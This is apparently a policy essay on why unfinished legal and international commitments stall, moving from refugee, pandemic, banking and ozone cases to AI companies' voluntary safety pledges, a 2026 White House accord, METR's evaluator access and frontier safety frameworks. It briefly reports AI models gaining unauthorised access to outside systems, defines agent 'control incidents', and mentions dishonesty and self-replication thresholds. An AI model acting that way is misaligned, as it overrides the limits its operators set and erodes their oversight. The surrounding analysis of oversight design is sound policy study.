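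The EU did not activate its Temporary Protection Directive for two decades. *Why not Activated?* (Genç and Şirin Öner, 2019) reviews the crises in which governments might have used it. In 2011, after uprisings in Tunisia and Libya, Italy asked for activation with Malta's support. The paper cites estimates that about 27,000 Tunisians and 12,000 Libyans had fled, which the other governments said was too few to count as a mass influx. From 2014, the conflict in Ukraine displaced more than 2.8 million people, most of them within the country. Poland received the most in the EU but did not ask for activation.

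The largest test of the EU's Temporary Protection Directive before 2022 came in 2015, when nearly a million refugees and migrants reached Europe by sea, many of them from Syria. Academics and aid workers called for the directive to be activated, and a member of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether the legal conditions had been met. The Commission did not propose activation. According to Agence Europe, the Commission and the member states thought the conditions weren't met and preferred to relocate people from the countries where they had landed. Ministers agreed to move 160,000 people out of Italy and Greece, but Hungary and some others resisted the quotas.

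Genç and Şirin Öner read the 149 documents in the EU's legal database that cited the directive. They found hardly any argument about the minimum rights it grants but a great deal about burden-sharing. In 2016 the Commission similarly blamed the directive's non-use mainly on the lack of a compulsory way to share responsibility. It also suggested that member states might consider repeal. In 2020 it proposed replacing the directive with a scheme whose trigger would compare the number of arrivals with a country's population and economic output.

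Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within three days ministers had indicated broad support for using the directive. The Commission made its proposal on 2 March, and the Council adopted it unanimously on 4 March. The wording of the definition had not changed. About 4.4 million people had registered by October 2022, and The Brussels Times' *EU extends Ukraine refugee protections but with stricter entry rule for newcomers* gives a figure of 4.38 million for May 2026. Governments have agreed to continue the scheme until March 2028.

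The activation of the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022 challenged scholars' earlier view that its drafting explained why it had not been used. In *Reasons for the Activation of the Temporary Protection Directive in 2022*, Ineli Ciger (2022) revisits six reasons she had given for the directive's non-use in a 2018 book, including the vague trigger, the complicated procedure, the difficulty of finding a majority when only a few countries were affected, and the fear that activation would attract more migrants. None of these stopped the Council from activating the directive in 2022. She concludes that all six came down to a lack of political will, and attributes the change to a double standard in favour of white, Christian Europeans and to the EU's direct interest in resisting Russian aggression.

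Her evidence is strong against the idea that a vague trigger makes a law unusable, but weaker on why governments behaved differently, because the crises differed in several ways at once. She accepts that so many people may have arrived from Ukraine that nobody could doubt there was a mass influx. By 5 March 2022, Poland alone had received 756,000 people. Ukrainians could also enter the EU for 90 days without a visa, so refusing to activate the directive would not have kept them out. The Council also let them choose where to register, which avoided a fight over quotas. One activation isn't enough to tell how much each of these factors mattered.

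The vague definition did make the earlier refusals easier. If the directive had set a threshold of 500,000 displaced people in a year, the 2011 arrivals would have fallen far short of it. In 2015, though, governments would probably have had to activate the scheme or openly break their own law. Without a number, they could say that the conditions weren't met and nobody could prove them wrong. The same wording let them act within eight days when they wanted to. A law that allows ministers to stop an AI system in an undefined "emergency" would likewise let them act quickly or refuse to act.

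### The pandemic annex, eighteen months on

The Pandemic Agreement is much younger than the other cases, and governments may yet finish its pathogen annex. Third World Network's Ramakrishnan reports that at their September 2026 session, negotiators were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and genetic databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. The draft defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Someone would have to judge that before any emergency happened, and delegates had not settled how to assess the risk, whether to add a list of examples, or whether to exclude influenza viruses.

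WHO's director-general called the annex "the last piece of the puzzle" when the talks missed their first deadline in May 2026 (statement reproduced in Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). Three more sessions followed, in July, September and November. In September, some delegations told Third World Network that there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, was joining the leadership of the talks as the November session began. That session ended without a final text, and WHO's target is still May 2027.

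Countries were able to adopt the Pandemic Agreement in 2025 because they left the hardest dispute, over the exchange, to a later annex. Article 43 of the UN Charter similarly left troop contributions to later special agreements, but the Charter took effect without them, so the permanent members got their seats and vetoes whether or not they ever supplied any troops. By contrast, no state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the annex exists. Governments that value the rest of the treaty therefore have a reason to finish the annex, but those that dislike its likely terms can delay the whole treaty by delaying the annex.

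### Dodd-Frank and bankers' bonuses

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of banking and financial markets that became law in July 2010. Congress set many goals and told regulators to write rules to achieve them. The law firm Davis Polk, which published regular reports on their progress, counted 398 required rules, most with a deadline set by Congress.

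By July 2013, on Davis Polk's count, 279 of the deadlines had passed and regulators had finished 107 of the rules due, or 38 percent. A year later they had finished 153 of 280, or 55 percent. Only one more deadline had passed in that year, so almost all of the 46 newly finished rules must have been late. The firm's count of finished rules included late ones, so regulators had met at most 38 percent of the deadlines that had passed by July 2013, and probably fewer.

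About 70 percent of the Dodd-Frank rules were final by mid-2016. Postponement typically delayed a rule by some years, and banks operated without it in the meantime. This is the only one of the cases with a known total from which to calculate a completion rate, but the rate covers one American statute rather than unfinished commitments in general.

The rules required by Section 956 are among those that regulators never issued. Many people blamed the crisis partly on bonuses that rewarded bankers for short-term profits without penalizing them for later losses. Section 956 requires regulators to ban incentive pay that encourages "inappropriate risks" at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets, and to make those institutions report how their incentive pay works. Congress left regulators to decide what counted as inappropriate or excessive, and gave them nine months, until April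 2011, to do so.

The regulators proposed a rule that spring, received many comments and did not finish it. They tried again in 2016 with a stricter draft. At the largest banks, senior executives would have had to wait four years for 60 percent of any annual bonus that was not part of a long-term incentive plan, and banks could have reclaimed bonuses for seven years after paying them. The regulators did not finish that draft either. In 2024 some of the agencies proposed the 2016 text again, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission did not join them. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he would first like to understand what problem the rule would solve. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew its support in March 2025, almost fourteen years after the deadline.

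Six agencies have to issue the rule jointly, so any one of them can block it, and their leaders change with elections. But five agencies also had to agree on the Volcker rule, the part of Dodd-Frank that stops banks from trading for their own profit, and they finished it in December 2013, about two years late. Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic of multiple approvals therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why the six-agency rule failed.

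The two provisions differed in what would happen without a rule. Congress wrote the Volcker ban into the statute and made it take effect in July 2012 even if regulators hadn't finished the rule. Banks then needed the rule to know which trades remained legal. Under section 956, nothing changes until the agencies act. Banks can meanwhile set bonuses under looser guidance from 2010, so a bank that dislikes the proposed limits gains from delay. The Volcker rule also had more public attention and the president's backing, so the automatic start may not fully explain the different outcomes.

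Powell's remark fits another explanation for stalling. In 2010 few politicians would have asked what problem a limit on bankers' bonuses was meant to solve. By 2024 the financial crisis was sixteen years old, and the agencies were in effect reconsidering whether they wanted a rule that Congress had already ordered them to make.

### Age checks that a minister could start, or not

Part 3 of the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to make sure under-18s could not normally reach their material. A regulator would be able to have payment services withdrawn from a site that refused and to order internet providers to block it.

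Parliament left the regulator to publish guidance on acceptable age checks. It left ministers to appoint that regulator, define which sites counted as commercial, and choose the day the duty would begin. The Act set no deadline for the duty to begin.

The government and Parliament supplied most of the missing detail. In early 2018 the government appointed the British Board of Film Classification, which already rated films by age, and by the end of that year Parliament had approved the guidance and the definition. The government missed its first target date of April 2018 and later announced a start on 15 July 2019. Less than a month before that date, the minister responsible, Jeremy Wright, told Parliament that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the guidance, as EU law then required, and that the start would be delayed by about six months. In October his successor, Nicky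 Morgan, announced that the government would not bring the duty into force and would pursue its aims through a broader law on online harms.

That law, the Online Safety Act, passed in 2023 and repealed Part 3. The Act's age-check duties for sites that host pornography took full effect on 25 July 2025, six years and ten days after the start date the government had abandoned.

By the time of the 2019 delay, the definition, regulator and approved guidance were in place and sellers of age-check software had prepared for the start, so none of the delay came from not knowing what to write. The forgotten notification was an ordinary administrative failure of the kind Pressman and Wildavsky found in Oakland, and someone could have fixed it within months. The delay became abandonment because a minister could drop the duty simply by not setting a start date, without the vote in Parliament that an open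 repeal would have required.

Part 3 was ready in 2019, and ministers didn't have to give it up while they worked on a broader bill that nobody had yet introduced. Morgan did have an argument on the merits, because Part 3 did not cover social media, where children also come across pornography, and the later law does. Someone could reasonably prefer a broad regime in 2025 to a narrow one in 2019.

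### Why the ozone limits arrived

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Scientists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the convention, states agreed to cooperate on research and to take "appropriate measures" against harmful activities.

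The countries at the conference did not agree to cut CFCs by any amount. One group, including the United States, Canada and the Nordic states, wanted limits on spray cans, which several of them had already restricted at home. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little because they had capacity to spare. Each side proposed the measure that would mainly have burdened the other. The conference passed a separate resolution asking for more talks and, if possible, a protocol in 1987.

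Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on time, in September 1987. It required industrialised countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 percent from 1993, and cut it by half from 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase these CFCs out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Every UN member eventually joined the protocol.

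On paper, the Vienna Convention was no better protected against a stall than the other commitments.

| Commitment | Date set for the missing part | Who had to supply it | What happened until they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43 | "As soon as possible" | The Security Council and each contributing state | The Council asked for volunteers |
| Temporary Protection Directive | None | The Commission, then a qualified majority of states | Ordinary asylum rules applied |
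| Pandemic annex | May 2026, now May 2027 | WHO's member states | No state could sign the agreement |
| Dodd-Frank section 956 | April 2011 | Six US agencies jointly | Banks followed looser guidance |
| Digital Economy Act, Part 3 | None in the Act | One minister, for the start date | Sites had no duty to check ages |
| Vienna Convention | 1987, if possible | The negotiating governments | No international limit on CFCs applied |

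The target date in the 1985 ozone text was only a request, many governments had to agree, and manufacturers could go on producing CFCs if the talks failed. The Pandemic Agreement puts more pressure on its negotiators, because nothing takes effect without the annex. So something other than the wording of the 1985 text must mainly explain the ozone success.

New evidence was part of the reason. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The discovery kept public attention on ozone at the stage when attention often fades.

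The manufacturers' interests also shifted. A fairly small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. American companies expected restrictions at home anyway, and an international agreement would bind their foreign competitors too. They also had some prospect of selling substitutes. Banks facing section 956 had no comparable reason to want a rule, and no state stood to earn anything from placing its soldiers under Article 43.

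The negotiators then wrote a protocol that made staying outside unattractive. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later stopped exporting to them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. These terms addressed who would bear the burden, a question that EU governments kept returning to over refugees and that still divides the pandemic talks.

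It is hard to tell which of these conditions was necessary, since they all appeared within about three years of each other. CFCs were also an easier problem than many, because they were a handful of chemicals with identifiable makers. Officials could measure CFC production in tonnes, but there is no equally simple unit for the danger of an AI model.

The ozone negotiators, however, acted before the science was certain. In September 1987 most governments had not yet accepted that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and the decisive measurements came from aircraft flying there while the conference met in Montreal. The 50 percent cut was a political compromise, and it turned out to be too small. The parties could correct it quickly because the protocol required regular scientific reviews and allowed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption to tighten the cuts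 for everyone. The negotiators also postponed the procedure for dealing with countries that broke the rules. The parties adopted an interim version in 1990 and a final one in 1992.

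## What became of the joint pledges made by AI companies and governments?

AI companies and governments have made three main rounds of voluntary joint safety pledges since 2023: eight commitments to the White House in 2023, a promise at the 2024 Seoul summit to set risk thresholds, and the White House accord of September 2026. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, none of these pledges has a procedure for dealing with those who break it. So far, companies have responded best to a promise that named a document and a date for publishing it.

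### Eight promises that nobody monitored

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws, share what they learned about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

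The July version covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If the best model on the market scored 100 on some agreed scale and a company improved its own model from 80 to 95, the July version would not have covered the new model. When the second group signed, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the same improvement would count. There was still no agreed scale for "overall" power.

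*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their word. The commitments contained no test for this, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it met.

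The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13 percent (four points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scores went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group.

The companies scored lowest, an average of 17 percent, on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

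These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, so the promise to report made little sense for them. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on the companies' own accounts. A company could also earn points for work it would have done without any pledge, so the study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did.

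Wang and colleagues trace much of this uncertainty to the design of the pledge. Companies made public promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report progress to the public. The researchers suggest that signatories could publish a report after six months listing what they did for each commitment. Such reports would have taken little effort, and outsiders could have begun to distinguish companies that had not acted from those that had acted without disclosing it.

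### The thresholds due in Paris

Ten months after the first White House round, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The text, held in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the 2023 promises, including the one on model weights. Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta signed both sets of commitments, and all four were among the eleven companies that scored zero for weight security at the end of 2024.

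The companies' main new promise was to set "thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The pledge therefore specified who would set the missing thresholds and by when.

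Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework, or at least a draft, by the end of the Paris summit.

| Outcome | Original signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework on time | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft on time and the final version late | xAI |
| Appear to have published no comparable framework by the deadline | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

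xAI had planned to finish its framework within three months of the draft, but the final version came out in August 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study that criticised Amazon's wording on pauses, graded twelve frameworks. They came from the ten companies in the first two rows and from NVIDIA and Magic, which joined the pledge later.

The deadline seems to have made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, so those didn't result from the pledge. Naver published its framework the following month. The other six companies published theirs in February 2025, shortly before or during that month's summit. That timing is hard to explain without the deadline, although the companies might have published eventually anyway.

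The Seoul text includes the sentence "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but nobody had the job of deciding whether a company's framework met that standard. A company could publish a framework that described its worst risks in general terms and still claim to have met the deadline. Frameworks differ widely in precision, and companies have since rewritten several of them.

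In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union also said they would work to identify thresholds for severe risks from frontier models, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. About sixty countries signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

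In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies met in Paris and signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They cited the Seoul commitments and promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but the declaration contains no thresholds and no date for the framework. The signatories include the United Kingdom, France, Japan and Canada, but neither the United States nor South Korea, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit. The declaration came almost thirty months after Seoul, about as long as governments took to agree on ozone limits after the Vienna Convention.

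The companies probably did better than the governments partly because their task was easier. Each company could write a framework without anyone else's consent, and journalists could list the companies that hadn't written one. The governments had to agree with each other, and if they produced nothing, no single government was clearly to blame.

### Four layers of control and no sanction

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House accord with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Over the summer, companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed testing incidents. Microsoft had signed both earlier pledges, but its chief executive, Satya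 Nadella, attended the meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord consists mainly of four "layers" of controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force and, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added the first dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out.

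| Layer | What the September text left out | What the December meeting added |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) | Deadline, thresholds, tests, and what to do with a dangerous model | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Deadline, and any power to delay a release | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
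| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Deadline, method, access to information, and a right to publish | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Deadline, and a test of who counts as independent | "Aim" to have the committee meet by 31 January 2027 and review compliance |

The 2026 accord's most important omission is a trigger. A company must monitor its models and fix "issues", but no finding obliges it to hold a model back. The Seoul pledge at least had a trigger, which was a risk that a company could not keep below its thresholds.

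This also limits what an audit can achieve. The external auditor has to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are intended to do. Suppose its monitoring shows that a model can plan a serious cyberattack, and its written procedure is to inform a vice-president and continue with the launch. If someone informs the vice-president, the controls have worked as intended, and the auditor would have to report that. The board's committee could still decide that the launch was an issue to fix, but no standard in the accord would require it to.

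The accord lets companies choose their own auditors. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength, because it avoids government licensing and lets methods change as AI does. But a company could reject an auditor that insists on publishing its findings, hire one that will keep them private, and still comply. The accord also has no common testing method that would make auditors' reports comparable, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

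Some of the details came quickly. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 16 October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. If an outsider tricks the agent with a malicious prompt, the definition doesn't apply, because the action counts as instructed. The agencies also defined a near miss. An auditor could use these definitions to decide which events a company must disclose, although people will still disagree about what is "significant".

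The December dates came 65 days after the signing, so the accord has moved faster than the 2023 commitments, which never got a reporting date. The order of the dates is awkward, though, because companies must hire an auditor by the end of December but have another month to set the minimum standards that the auditor might check. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day those standards are due. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the news site Semafor, adds that the companies and officials had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor.

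Press accounts differ on how firm the deadlines are. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says the consequences of missing one are unknown. If there are none, "binding" can only mean that the companies have promised to meet the deadlines.

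Outsiders will find it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor or formed a committee, but harder to judge whether its "minimum internal standards" are any good, particularly if the company doesn't publish them. A company could meet all the December deadlines and still have no threshold at which it would stop a release.

### Sixty days to define "super intelligence"

On the day he signed the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the executive order, explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The president's science and technology adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him a legislative proposal defining the new term and assessing whether that definition should modify, expand or replace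 the existing definition of artificial intelligence.

It is unclear whether the adviser met the deadline. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, but the order doesn't require publication, so the adviser may have delivered one privately. Earlier deadlines give some reason for doubt. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (April 2026) discusses AI work the administration had ordered, including a Commerce Department review meant to identify "onerous" state AI laws.

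Little happens if the proposal is late. Agencies keep using the new name with the old definition, and only Congress can change the definition in a statute. A new definition could later have a large effect on which products the laws cover. If Congress defined super intelligence as systems that outperform human experts and substituted it for the current term, many ordinary AI products might fall outside laws that now cover them. A broader definition could extend those laws to new products. Missing the deadline would not directly affect the four layers, because the order places no new duties on companies and does not mention the accord.

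### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators before it signed the accord. In September, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, these evaluators would be able to examine safety practices, investigate incidents, study how a company trains its models, and publish with limited restrictions.

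About a month later, on 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

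The right to publish is the most developed part of the arrangement. METR can publish its reports on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, drawing on TechCrunch, reports that METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified. If Anthropic used the customer-data exception to hide an embarrassing incident, METR could at least say that it disagreed.

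Anthropic divides evaluators into three tiers, and those below the top tier have weaker rights. METR was the only one in the top tier when the scheme began. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. The accord requires only "an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a signatory could try to satisfy it with an arrangement like the lowest tier.

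Some security specialists doubt that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the scheme to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. The two views are compatible. Six people can learn far more from inside the company than from a published report, but they will have to choose what to read, so finding no problems will be weaker evidence than finding several.

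Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct. Published accounts of METR's arrangement with Anthropic describe access and publication but no power to delay a release. If METR concluded that a model was unsafe, its report could embarrass Anthropic or persuade its board, but Anthropic could still release the model. The invented developer concedes much more by promising to be bound by its evaluator's finding.

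In October, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also reported that OpenAI had promised a similar scheme, in which third parties would evaluate its models. These reports present OpenAI's plan as a promise, while Anthropic's evaluator had already started. To match Anthropic's arrangement, OpenAI would have to decide who the evaluators are, when they start, which systems they can see and whether they can publish without its permission.

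The accord did not create this arrangement, since Amodei made the pledge first and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports during the previous year. Anthropic can count METR toward the accord's third layer, so a signatory that already works with evaluators may find that layer easy to satisfy. The accord is more likely to change what a company does if it had no plans to work with evaluators.

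### Do loose pledges turn into law?

Supporters of voluntary pledges argue that a vague promise can establish a practice that lawmakers later make compulsory. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord as saying, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Arnold & Porter describe several ways the steps could become compulsory without a new statute. Customers may write the four layers into contracts, and insurers and courts may come to treat them as part of reasonable care. Agencies often base rules on what an industry already does. Companies that never signed could then have to meet the same standards.

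The 2023 commitments give this argument little support at the federal level. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. This turned a promise into a legal duty, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The companies had expected their commitments to fill the gap until regulation arrived. Two years after signing, the commitments were still in place, but the regulation had not arrived and nobody was monitoring whether companies kept them.

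The Seoul pledge is a better example. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for frameworks. By then ten of the original Seoul signatories had written one, at least in draft. Lawmakers could point to an existing practice, and companies that already followed it had less reason to object. The pledge may not have caused the California law, however, because legislators there had introduced a bill requiring safety protocols in February 2024, three months before the pledge.

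The California law also shares the pledge's main gap, because it requires developers to have thresholds but lets them choose their own. Ministers had promised to work on shared thresholds, but none existed for a legislature to copy. On this evidence, a loose pledge can help turn companies' existing practices into law, but it does much less to settle a question that companies and governments have avoided.

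A pledge can also make a law seem less necessary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Trump presented the accord as an alternative to new rules and said that AI companies should police themselves. Companies have also continued to sign pledges. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have now signed five such documents since 2023.

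Some signatories want legislation. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes principles for AI laws and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. OpenAI has also published proposals. Democrats will lead the next Congress. If Congress codified the accord's four layers as written, each company would have a legal duty to work with an outside auditor, but the auditor would still have no right to see a particular document, publish a finding or delay a release.

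## How have AI companies' own safety policies held up when their limits were reached?

The Seoul pledge left each company to decide in its own safety framework which risks were "intolerable". These frameworks pair dangerous capabilities with safeguards. Some safeguards stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Others stop users from getting dangerous help, for example by training the model to refuse or by adding a classifier, a program that flags forbidden requests and answers.

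In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no significant risk of catastrophe. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at ASL-3. Anthropic had to make the weights of such a model hard for criminals to steal before training it, and could release it only if experts had attacked it and found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic could build the model but not the safeguards, it had to pause.

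### What twelve frameworks specify and what they postpone

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025.

| Part of the framework | Companies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
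| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All twelve companies explained how they might change their frameworks, but Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

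Even these counts are generous, because METR recorded whether a framework covers a subject rather than how firmly. METR credits NVIDIA with "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which leaves open when a pause is necessary. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta can't reduce the risk. Meta could argue that this promise doesn't apply if a rival's model already enables the same scenario.

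xAI is unusual in publishing numbers. It will deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and has a dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK. A model that was dishonest 49 percent of the time would pass, so a precise threshold can still be a weak one.

Most of the other companies describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft argues that this gives it flexibility while methods of assessing risk are still developing. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw complains of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps" in risk management. Inconclusive tests also make numerical thresholds hard to set. According to the same report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because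 testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Companies most often postpone the details for the most dangerous models. Microsoft says that security at its highest risk level will "likely include" tamper-resistant workstations and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Magic, a small developer of coding models, put off its detailed tests and its full list of safeguards, but it committed to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before the tests are ready, and to wait until they are.

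The policies are also vague about outside checks. All twelve companies mention oversight, but the overseers can be a committee of the company's own executives. OpenAI agrees in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to have third parties test a model if it decides the model warrants deeper testing, but only "when available and feasible".

### Anthropic's promise to define the next level in time

In 2023 Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels for later. Nobody had yet built the models those levels would cover, and the company admitted it was "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define the tests for each of these levels before training any model at the level below.

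If a model in training had reached ASL-3 before Anthropic had written the ASL-4 tests, the company would have had to stop training it until the tests existed. Few unfinished commitments have such a strong default. Anthropic said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable aspect of its safety policy.

Anthropic could also change the policy with its board's approval, and the 2026 edition includes a log of the main changes. In October 2024 the company loosened several requirements. A model that succeeded at half of a set of self-replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards under the 2023 text, but needed only further testing and faster preparation under the new one. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between its current models and the danger level, and extended the interval between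 full assessments from three months to six. It gave reasons for each change. For example, it no longer thought that early self-replication called for ASL-3, and it had found that quarterly testing left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below it. It considered this needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. Instead, it would review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Within two months it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, about when the old promise would have required it to have defined the tests for the next level.

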